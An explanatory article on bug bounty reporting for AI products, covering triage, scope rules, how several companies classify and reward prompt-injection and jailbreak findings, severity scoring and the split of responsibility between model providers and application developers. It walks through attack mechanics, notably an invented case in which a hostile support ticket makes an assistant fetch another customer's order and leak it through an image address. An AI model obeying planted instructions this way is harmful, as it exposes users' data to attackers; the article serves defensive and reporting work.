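# Bug bounty reporting for AI systems: who is responsible for a prompt-injection finding, and what gets a report fixed

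## How bug bounties work and what an LLM feature is made of

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its products. These outsiders call themselves hackers or security researchers, and many work through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts programmes for companies. In recent years companies have extended these offers to products built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes covering AI products had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%.

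A flaw that works through a language model raises two problems that ordinary flaws seldom do. One company may have trained the model and another built the product around it, so it may be unclear which should fix the flaw. The faulty behaviour may also appear on one attempt and not on the next. The person reviewing the report is the first to face both problems, usually within days of its arrival.

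### From submission to publication

HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* describes the usual sequence for researchers. The researcher submits a written description of the flaw with numbered steps for reproducing it, and the platform acknowledges receipt automatically. Triage, the first review, typically follows within two to four business days. An analyst from HackerOne or from the company itself repeats the steps and judges whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether the programme covers it. An analyst who cannot reproduce the flaw, or cannot see what harm it does, moves the report to a state called "needs more info". A report that stays there for more than 30 days closes automatically, according to HackerOne's *Report States*.

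The company makes its own assessment roughly four to ten days after the analyst validates the report. GitLab, a software company, publishes its internal procedure in its *HackerOne Process*. Its staff recheck the platform's validation, rule out duplicates and intended features, and calculate a severity score using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This industry formula rates a flaw from 0 to 10. They then open an internal issue with a due date before marking the report as "triaged". On HackerOne, "triaged" means that the flaw is live and reproducible and the company intends to fix it, although in rare cases a later review reverses the decision.

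For AI products, the severity rating depends heavily on who is harmed. The sample scale in HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run programmes, rates a flaw as critical if it lets an attacker use an assistant to change another user's password. A flaw that discloses sensitive information about another user is medium, and one that discloses only the current user's information is low.

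The *Post-Submission Guide* puts payment about two weeks after submission in its timeline but after the repair elsewhere, so practice probably differs between programmes. HackerOne gives no typical time for the repair, noting only that companies prioritise critical and high-severity flaws. The researcher may test the repair before the company closes the report as "resolved". Anyone who later finds a way around the repair has to file a new report.

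Publication is the last stage, and the company largely controls it. Under one of HackerOne's three settings, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if the company neither approves nor refuses. Under another, the report stays private until the company expressly agrees to publish it, and the third doesn't allow publication. Researchers need approval to publish a report even if the company closed it without acting on it.

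How a report is closed also affects the researcher's reputation score on the platform. "Resolved" adds seven points, "not applicable" subtracts five, and "spam" subtracts ten. "Informative" leaves the score unchanged. It covers accurate reports that require no action, including those about a known issue (a flaw the vendor has already acknowledged) or a risk the company has chosen to accept.

Reviewers in 2026 work through this process under a heavy load because AI tools have made plausible reports easy to produce. Apple limited the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes for a similar reason (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Platforms have turned to AI as well. HackerOne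 (2025) said its analysts used its AI assistant, Hai, to summarise reports, and that it planned to have Hai make and justify many decisions to close invalid and duplicate ones.

### Disclosure programmes, scope, duplicates and safe harbour

A vulnerability disclosure programme tells outsiders where to send a report, what to put in it and how the company will evaluate it, but it doesn't pay for reports. A bounty programme adds payment, a reward table and response targets, as HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* explains. For an AI researcher, whether a company has any reporting channel matters more than which kind it has. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 40% ran a paid bounty, about 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and another 21 companies (8%) offered only a contact address or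 similar channel. The remaining 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% of the whole sample mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Both kinds of programme define a scope, meaning the products and types of flaw the company wants to hear about. Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* recommends listing the scope exhaustively. For AI products, HackerOne advises companies to list each component, including the chat window, the file processor and any service the AI can reach, and to state in plain terms what must not happen. Its sample rule is that an assistant should not reach other users' data or change the current user's account.

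A duplicate is a report of something the company already knows, whether from an earlier researcher or from its own staff. HackerOne also lets a company mark several reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all. This matters especially for language models, because an attacker can phrase the same attack in countless ways. Two researchers who submit differently worded attacks may have found the same weakness, and the company may pay only the first.

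Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. In many countries, anti-hacking laws are broad enough that a well-meant test could otherwise lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. HackerOne defines good faith as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. This definition excludes extortion. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent companies from suing.

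Probing a model's behaviour did not always fit the definition of security research, so HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not widen the programme's scope. A researcher who tests one company's chatbot may therefore have no protection from the separate company that supplies its model. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour clause of any kind, compared with 18% of the rest.

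### The parts of an LLM feature

The language model is one part of the chatbot or assistant that a customer sees. The model provider trains and supplies the model, and the application developer builds a product around it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill both roles when they sell their own chatbots, but a bank or a retailer usually rents a model and writes the rest.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
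|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates text from everything in its input | Model provider |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions, usually out of the user's sight | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts the model did not learn in training | Application developer runs the search; outsiders may have written the text |
| Tools | Let the model act, for example by looking up a record or sending an email | Application developer |
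| Output display | Turns the model's text into a page with links and images | Application developer |
| Permission checks | Decide whose data a request may reach | Application developer |

This allocation broadly follows the "responsibility model" of Thacker, a bug bounty hunter who wrote a guide to finding flaws in AI applications. He borrowed the idea from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what they run on it. Thacker makes both companies responsible for resisting hostile input, and most arguments over ownership begin with that shared duty.

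Much of the trouble involves retrieval and display. In retrieval, the application searches a database for passages similar to the user's question and pastes them into the model's input alongside the system prompt and the question. The developer controls the search but often not the passages, which may be web pages, emails or uploaded files. For display, many applications let the model format its answers with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. A picture in Markdown is a web address that the reader's browser contacts without a click. Thacker points out that a manipulated model can put private data into the address, which sends the data to whoever runs the server there.

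### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection broadly means using text in a model's input to steer it away from what its developer or user wants. The term dates from 2022, and researchers still use it in wider and narrower senses.

In direct prompt injection, the user's own input makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. Thacker's guide gives the example of a customer who talks a car maker's chatbot into agreeing to sell a truck for one dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the injected instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and steer it against the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025,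 gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains instructions, hidden from the recruiter, for the screening software to approve the application.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, such as nudity from an image generator. The same message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection. For a bounty programme, the more useful distinction is between attacks that only change what the attacker sees and attacks that reach someone else's data or account.

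### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software that developers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a vulnerable website passes them to its database as part of its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never run the text as a command. David C warns security staff against expecting an equivalent for language models. A model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any fetched documents as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and uses them only to predict the next token. Developers can label the pieces and train the model to give some more weight than others, but training only makes the model tend to follow the labels, and the software doesn't enforce them.

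Experiments show how weak that tendency can be. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from someone else. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user that did not belong in it. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited version, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7% over 300 examples. Markers around the pasted text reduced the error significantly in 19 of the 20 models; the rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both rates to zero. However, nobody in this test was trying to deceive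 the models, as an attacker would.

There is also a theoretical argument that no amount of training will remove the problem entirely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

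½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time. The two sets do overlap at the point where text enters the model, because instructions and ordinary writing share most of their vocabulary and each token has the same representation wherever it came from. For the later stages of processing, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap, and support the assumption with measurements on one small model.

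The rest of the proof concerns training. A model cannot answer questions about untrusted text unless that text influences its output, and developers can train against only a finite number of the endless ways to encode the same content. So no defence that works solely inside such a model can guarantee that the form of an untrusted text will never affect a decision such as whether to use a tool. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and they could in principle become very rare. It also does not cover designs that enforce separation by other means, including permission checks that run outside the model. Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of text with its origin and carrying that label through every stage of processing.

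Products on the market do not yet offer that kind of assurance. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, still called it unsolved in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Fogel added that the stakes had risen because a successful injection, which once produced only a bad answer, can now set off a chain of actions.

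### Source and sink

If some injections will always get through, the practical task is to find where hostile text comes in and what it can reach. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies two long-standing security terms, source and sink, to AI products. The source is where attacker-controlled text enters the system, and the sink is the function that can do harm, such as sending an email, loading an image or running a command. An attacker needs both. If an assistant can only summarise a hostile email for its reader, the only risk is a misleading summary. Similarly, a powerful tool is much safer in a system that reads nothing from strangers.

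Teaching slides from UT Austin list emails, web pages and proposed code changes among the common sources, and the command line, files and network connections among the sinks. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let a single email make the assistant send out a user's files. The attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT usually attempt similar theft, trying to pass secrets from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some callers to lie convincingly, so it sets refund limits that do not depend on the worker's judgement.

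### An invented example: the shop's support assistant

In this invented example, an online shop has built a support assistant on a model that it rents from another company and cannot alter. Customers submit tickets through a web form. When a staff member opens a ticket, the assistant reads it, looks up orders with a tool and writes a summary. The summary appears in the staff member's browser with any formatting and images the model has included.

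An attacker files a ticket that begins as a complaint about a late parcel and goes on to give instructions meant for the assistant. The attack then runs as follows:

1. A member of staff opens the ticket, and the shop's software adds its text to the model's input, after the system prompt.
2. The model follows the planted instructions and requests a different customer's order. The lookup tool has the same access as the staff, so it returns that customer's name, home address and purchases.
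3. The model writes its summary and includes an image. The image's address points to a server that the attacker runs, and the order details form part of the address.
4. The browser contacts the server to fetch the image, and the attacker reads the details in the server's log.

The source is the ticket, and the sink is the automatic loading of images. The model provider supplied the model, while the shop wrote the system prompt, gave the lookup tool its access and chose to display images from any address. The attack sometimes fails because the model does not follow the planted instructions and just summarises the complaint about the parcel. When the attack works, the staff member has clicked only on the ticket and may notice only a small broken picture at the end of the summary.

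## What bounty programmes accept, exclude and pay for

Programmes for AI products separate vulnerabilities from content issues. A vulnerability has a security impact, meaning it lets an attacker read, change or do something without authorisation in a way that harms someone else. A content issue is a fault in the model's output, such as an insult, a false claim or instructions the model should have refused to give. Companies pay bounties for vulnerabilities and usually direct content issues to a feedback form.

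Two prompt injections with almost identical wording could be classified differently, depending on what they achieve. In its table for rating flaws in AI systems, Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it lets an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf. If the injection only influences the generated text, Microsoft calls the result a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

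Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google distinguishes this from both classic vulnerabilities and content faults. A vulnerability is a loophole that the company should close, but an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so the company keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale exploitation. For instance, an assistant that sends emails for its user could also send spam, but removing the email function would defeat the assistant's purpose.

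### Google's programme and the prompt-injection exclusion

Google began paying for AI flaws through its abuse programme in 2023. Its scope table excluded harmful uses of AI that were equally possible with other tools (Google, 2023). In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. By then, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

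Google's AI bug bounty programme sorts products into three tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard tier covers AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications, and the third tier covers most other AI integrations. The categories below combine the accounts of SecurityWeek and Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*.

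| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants a convincing, lasting fake on a Google-branded page that other users see | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
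| Context manipulation | Lastingly alters a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass, unauthorised usage, denial of service across users | Reaches blocked data or features, or shuts other users out | Under $5,000 |

Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. Google then multiplies the base reward if the report is well written or novel. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* quotes Google's announcement as putting the maximum at $30,000 after these multipliers, which explains the larger figure in some headlines, including that of Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

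Press accounts differ on whether Google's programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek wrote that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope, but Particle News reported that one of Google's own examples of a qualifying attack is an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. The two accounts are consistent if the exclusion concerns content. SecurityWeek describes the excluded findings as "content-related issues", and Google's stated objection to jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. On this reading, Google excludes a direct injection that changes what the attacker sees, and pays for an indirect one that causes any of the harms in the table. A researcher who relied on SecurityWeek's summary might not report a finding worth $20,000.

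Google wants content issues reported through the buttons inside its products. These reports should include the model, the context and other metadata, which Google's staff need to study the behaviour. Google says it does not pay for them because its reward programme exists to bring in security and abuse reports quickly.

### OpenAI's two programmes

In July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty rules classed issues with the content of prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope" unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI sent reports of content issues without such an impact to a feedback form.

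That left little room for attacks that hijack an AI agent without breaking into any server. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) therefore opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The first item in its scope is indirect injection, which OpenAI calls third-party prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must take over a victim's agent in at least half of attempts and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The rule covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products.

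The programme also accepts reports of:

- an OpenAI agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale;
- other harmful actions by an agent, if the researcher can point to plausible and material harm;
- model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and other leaks of company secrets;
- ways around account bans, trust checks and controls against automation.

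SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the scope includes connectors and integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Anyone testing these must also follow the terms of the third party that runs the tool.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks and other ways of getting around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are a model using rude language and one returning information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

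OpenAI's safety and security teams both review submissions and may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and on which team owns the problem. A transfer can greatly affect the researcher's reward, because the security programme pays far more. The safety programme launched with a maximum of $7,500, for high-severity, consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the security programme now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the developer platform. An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for report quality and the researcher's past contributions.

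The boundary between the safety and security programmes is blurry for prompt injection. OpenAI directs researchers to the security programme for flaws that let someone access data or functions beyond their permissions. A hijacked agent that sends its user's files to a stranger arguably does this, yet OpenAI lists such attacks under safety. The cause may determine which programme applies. If the agent leaked the files only because the model followed instructions on a hostile web page, the report probably stays in the safety programme. If the researcher also finds that OpenAI's software failed to check a permission, the security team has an ordinary defect to fix, and the report has a stronger case for the higher payment scale.

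### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's table rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. The rating is Critical only if the attack takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action from the victim (a "zero-click" attack). The same damage is rated Important if the victim must do anything, even click once. An assistant that processes incoming mail unprompted could be open to a zero-click attack, but if it reads a message only when its user asks for a summary, the attack depends on that request.

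Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays $12,000 to $30,000 for a flaw rated Critical and $4,000 to $12,000 for one rated Important, depending on the quality of the report. Findings rated Moderate or Low earn nothing. Microsoft also does not pay for injections that affect only the attacker or produce content that only the attacker sees.

The table lists extracting the system prompt as "not in scope", however sensitive the prompt, but rates extracting another user's confidential input to the model as Important. It gives no reason for the difference, which fits the rest of the scheme because a system prompt normally holds the developer's instructions and no other user's data. Extraction is also hard to prove, because a convincing invention can look just like the real prompt. Microsoft's bounty terms separately exclude cases in which the model only pretends to leak its system prompt. By contrast, 0DIN,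 a Mozilla-backed bounty programme that pays for flaws in many companies' models, lists system-prompt extraction in its $2,500 tier.

In the rest of Microsoft's table, severity also depends on whether an attack affects people other than the attacker. Poisoning a model, for example by adding altered records to its training data, is Critical if the model then makes decisions about other users or produces content for them, and Low if only the attacker sees the results.

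These rules and amounts date from November 2024. Microsoft revised the bounty four times in its first fourteen months, and in their study of 264 AI companies, Piao and colleagues found that it changed its AI rules more often than any other company they followed. Researchers should check the live page before relying on these amounts.

### Anthropic's split between code and model

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its public bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Under the rules of the same date, Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". Issues with the model's content and responses are out of scope, including jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucinations (statements the model makes up). Anthropic asks researchers to email those to a separate address.

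The rules do not name prompt injection, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection has to show that it exposes a fault in the software around the model. A likely example is bypassing the permission request that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, makes before running certain commands. Anthropic treats such bypasses as vulnerabilities, though it warns that many new reports will count as duplicates while it prepares a broader fix. But if the user has told Claude Code to accept all its edits automatically, and other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

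Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation. Features released as previews or betas count as non-core products for their first month. OpenAI plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for people who test new features.

### How common these rules are

The four companies above publish unusually detailed rules. To study the rest of the industry, Piao and colleagues sampled companies in nine AI categories from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy in its website's security file, on the bounty platforms and through web searches, and found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws.

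The researchers divided the passages about AI in those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two people independently coded the same 100 units to check that they agreed. The researchers also used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed since 2018. Their counts for some of the main types of flaw follow.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
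| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Jailbreaks came up only 11 times and prompt injection 14 times in a sample of 264 companies, so the results would change noticeably if two or three firms changed their positions. The counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which differ between passages for harmful output (45% and 42%) and for hallucinations (17% and 14%).

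Even so, the pattern matches the rules of the large companies. They nearly always accept flaws defined by their result, such as access to another customer's data. They are more divided about flaws defined by technique, and tend to reject those defined by what the model says. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read another customer's records could describe the finding as prompt injection or as access to another customer's data, and the second description is more likely to be accepted.

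The study also recorded companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was what they expected from a model, five said the flaws could not be reproduced consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and only two said they could not patch the flaw. Researchers can address the objections about impact and reproduction with a good report, but they can do little about a company's view that its model is working as intended.

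A company may fix an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention AI. The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but had not updated their policies to address AI. One of them, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had nonetheless fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. Only seven companies explicitly refused all AI reports. Among the 33 paid programmes that accepted AI flaws and published their rewards, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

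Piao and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, but its policy data end in August 2025, before Google's dedicated programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty existed. They classed OpenAI among the companies that accept reports of AI issues only through a separate, unpaid channel, which has not been true since March 2026.

### The argument over jailbreaks

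Jailbreaks are the most common point of disagreement between companies and researchers over scope. The argument for excluding them rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

Google's main argument is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and Microsoft's exclusion of self-directed attacks reflects the same view. This is usually right as a claim about security, since getting a chatbot to write an offensive poem does not give the user access to anyone else's email. The harm is also slight if the same material is easy to find through a web search, as Google reasoned in 2023. But the argument covers only harm to people using the system, and some output, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, could injure people who have never used it. The argument therefore justifies excluding trivial jailbreaks from a security programme but does not show that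 jailbreaks in general are harmless.

Duplicates are another difficulty. Differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness, and it is hard to tell when they do. Reviewers would have to make hundreds of doubtful decisions, many of which would anger someone. Companies do pay for indirect injections, which also come in many wordings, but reviewers can compare the route into the system and the function that did the damage, and treat two reports as one if the same repair would stop both. Ordinary jailbreaks have no such features to compare, so programmes that buy them have had to set their own criteria by requiring techniques that work widely. 0DIN, for instance, now accepts a jailbreak only if the researcher shows that it works across at least two of the content boundaries in its tests.

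Fixing an ordinary bug leaves one fewer to find, but if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, a company could pay for them indefinitely without making its model much safer. Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). This is a good reason not to pay a fixed price for every successful prompt, but a weaker one against paying only for rare and powerful techniques, as two companies do.

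In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers receive a set of harmful questions about biology and try to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. An earlier round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000. OpenAI raised the reward in its similar private programme from $25,000 to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026). Universal jailbreaks are probably much scarcer than ordinary ones, since neither company would have reason to keep raising its reward for something it could get in unlimited quantities. This evidence is indirect, because a higher reward may also reflect a greater fear of the harm.

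OpenAI argued in 2024 that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but changing a model's behaviour may take months of research and new training, with no guarantee of success. That describes the model well, but other parts of a product can be improved without retraining it. Anthropic's bounty, for example, tests its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that guard the model against requests for dangerous information. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, yet it now pays for prompt injections that hijack agents. Whether the company can fix the model directly therefore cannot explain why it treats these injections differently from model safety issues. The more consistent explanation is that a hijacked agent has an identifiable victim, and that the company can limit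 the damage by restricting what the agent may do.

Critics of the exclusion reply that companies are neglecting the failures the public encounters. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving the companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The comparison is limited because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours visible failures over quiet data theft. Many of these incidents may also have involved models that failed without any jailbreak, so the figures are evidence that harmful content is a real problem but give little indication of how much of it jailbreaks cause. Piao and colleagues do not call for bounties, but recommend that companies give such problems a dedicated reporting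 channel and monitor the trends.

On balance, companies have good reason to keep ordinary jailbreaks out of their general programmes, but the claim that jailbreaks do not matter is the weakest argument for doing so. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak is more than six times the maximum its safety programme offered at launch for a hijacked agent.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's targeted programmes select participants by application and require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may not publish a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has dealt with it. Google's AI bounty is more open, and its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers must give Google time to repair a flaw before they publish, but Google does not try to control what they then disclose.

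### Grading the support assistant

In the previous section's invented shop, a hostile support ticket made the assistant leak another customer's order. This example shows how much a rating depends on the rubric.

Under Microsoft's table, this is a prompt injection that takes another user's data. It is rated Important because a member of staff must open the ticket, which counts as user interaction. Opening tickets is what support staff do, so this requirement offers no real protection, but the rating depends only on whether the victim must act. The rating would rise to Critical if the assistant processed tickets as they arrived, without anyone opening them, and could send the data out by email. The flaw would drop to a content-related issue if the injected text could only make the summary flatter the attacker.

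HackerOne's sample scale rates flaws by the damage they do and has no entry for clicks. Exposing one other customer's name, address and purchases discloses sensitive information about another user, which is rated medium, but "broad" disclosure of sensitive information is rated high. The lookup tool has the same access as the staff, so an attacker could presumably collect more orders by filing more tickets. A researcher who demonstrates this safely, with several test accounts, has a good case for the higher rating. If the tool could also change a customer's password, the flaw would match one of HackerOne's examples of a critical finding, for which the sample reward is $7,000.

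The two ratings thus depend on different facts about the same attack. The researcher cannot raise the Microsoft rating by showing that more customers are exposed, or the HackerOne rating by showing that the staff member has to do less.

### Why CVSS fits poorly

Many programmes still rate AI findings with CVSS, the 0-to-10 formula that GitLab and others use for ordinary flaws. Its inputs include how the attacker reaches the system, whether a user must act, and how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, but not how often the attack succeeds. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes the difficulty of rating injections to the security industry's having designed its standard rubrics for systems whose specified behaviour is deterministic. A login page either authenticates a visitor correctly or it doesn't, whereas an injection may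 work only some of the time.

The closest input in CVSS 3.1 is attack complexity, which is high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control and low otherwise. Either rating is defensible for the shop's assistant, because the attacker can't control whether the model obeys but can file another ticket when it doesn't. Suppose the reviewer assumes an attack over the internet, no special privileges, one action by a user and a serious loss of confidentiality, with no other damage. The flaw then scores 6.5 with low complexity and 5.3 with high complexity.

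The reviewer must also judge whether the assistant and the staff member's browser are parts of one system or two separate ones, because CVSS raises the score when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. If they are separate, the low-complexity score rises from 6.5 (medium) to 7.4 (high). Two careful reviewers who agree on all the facts could therefore give scores more than two points apart.

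Because complexity has only two settings, an attack that works once in 20 attempts may receive the same score as one that works 19 times in 20. Microsoft's own table doesn't account for success rate either. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation when rating a finding, but does not say how much a low success rate reduces the rating.

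## How a prompt-injection finding is assigned to the model provider or the application developer

Companies can agree on a severity rating and still dispute which of them should fix the flaw. In the invented example, a shop's support assistant leaked a customer's order through an image. The shop could fairly object that a model should not follow instructions in a complaint about a parcel, and the model provider could fairly reply that the shop chose to load images from any address. Researchers have to anticipate this argument because, as Thacker warns, companies may refuse reports of flaws outside their control.

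### Thacker's responsibility table

Thacker's 2025 guide divides the work of securing an AI application into six areas and among three parties. A condensed version of his table follows.

| Area | Model provider | Application developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model | Primary: training data, design, basic abilities, biases | Limited influence through fine-tuning | None |
| Robustness to hostile input | Shared: makes the model more resistant, supplies tools and guidance | Shared: chooses the model, filters text, writes the system prompt | None |
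| Application logic | None | Primary: logins, permissions, validation, security of tools | Responsible use |
| Data security | Limited: keeps to its data-usage policies | Primary: protects user data and the sources the model reads | Follows the employer's AI policies |
| Input and output filters | Limited: may remove some risky characters | Primary: blocks hostile scripts and images that leak data | None |
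| Handling of reports | Shared: responds to reports about the model | Shared: responds to reports about the application, including flaws that work through the model | Reports flaws |

The provider is responsible for the core model because the developer can barely change it. Some providers let developers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, but developers cannot change its design or original training data.

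Robustness is the area where the provider's and the developer's responsibilities overlap. The provider trains the model to resist manipulation, and the developer chooses the model and how to instruct it. Thacker notes that models trained specifically to resist injection also refuse more requests, which can be a drawback for the developer.

The developer is entirely responsible for application logic because, in Thacker's words, "The model is a service." If the model requests a record and the shop's software returns it without checking who is entitled to it, the provider had no part in the decision. The developer is similarly responsible for data security. In one of Thacker's examples, a company includes internal documents in the database behind a public chatbot, which then supplies them to anyone who asks. The model is working correctly, and the company's mistake was to include the documents.

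Thacker also makes the developer mainly responsible for filtering. A provider cannot know where its model's text will end up, and text that is harmless in a plain text file may run as a script in a web page. The provider is responsible only for basic filtering, such as removing invisible characters.

The table is a good guide to what each company controls, but it isn't enough to settle a dispute. Each company handles reports about its own part, and the table gives no rule for a report that concerns both. It also lists the developer's filtering twice, once as part of the shared duty of robustness and once as a primary duty of the developer. An injection that a filter would have caught is therefore a joint failure under one row and mainly the developer's failure under the other.

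### The cloud analogy

Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* describes one version of the model that Thacker borrowed. A company with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it. When the company moves to the cloud, some of those responsibilities pass to Microsoft, and how many depends on whether it rents infrastructure, a platform or finished software.

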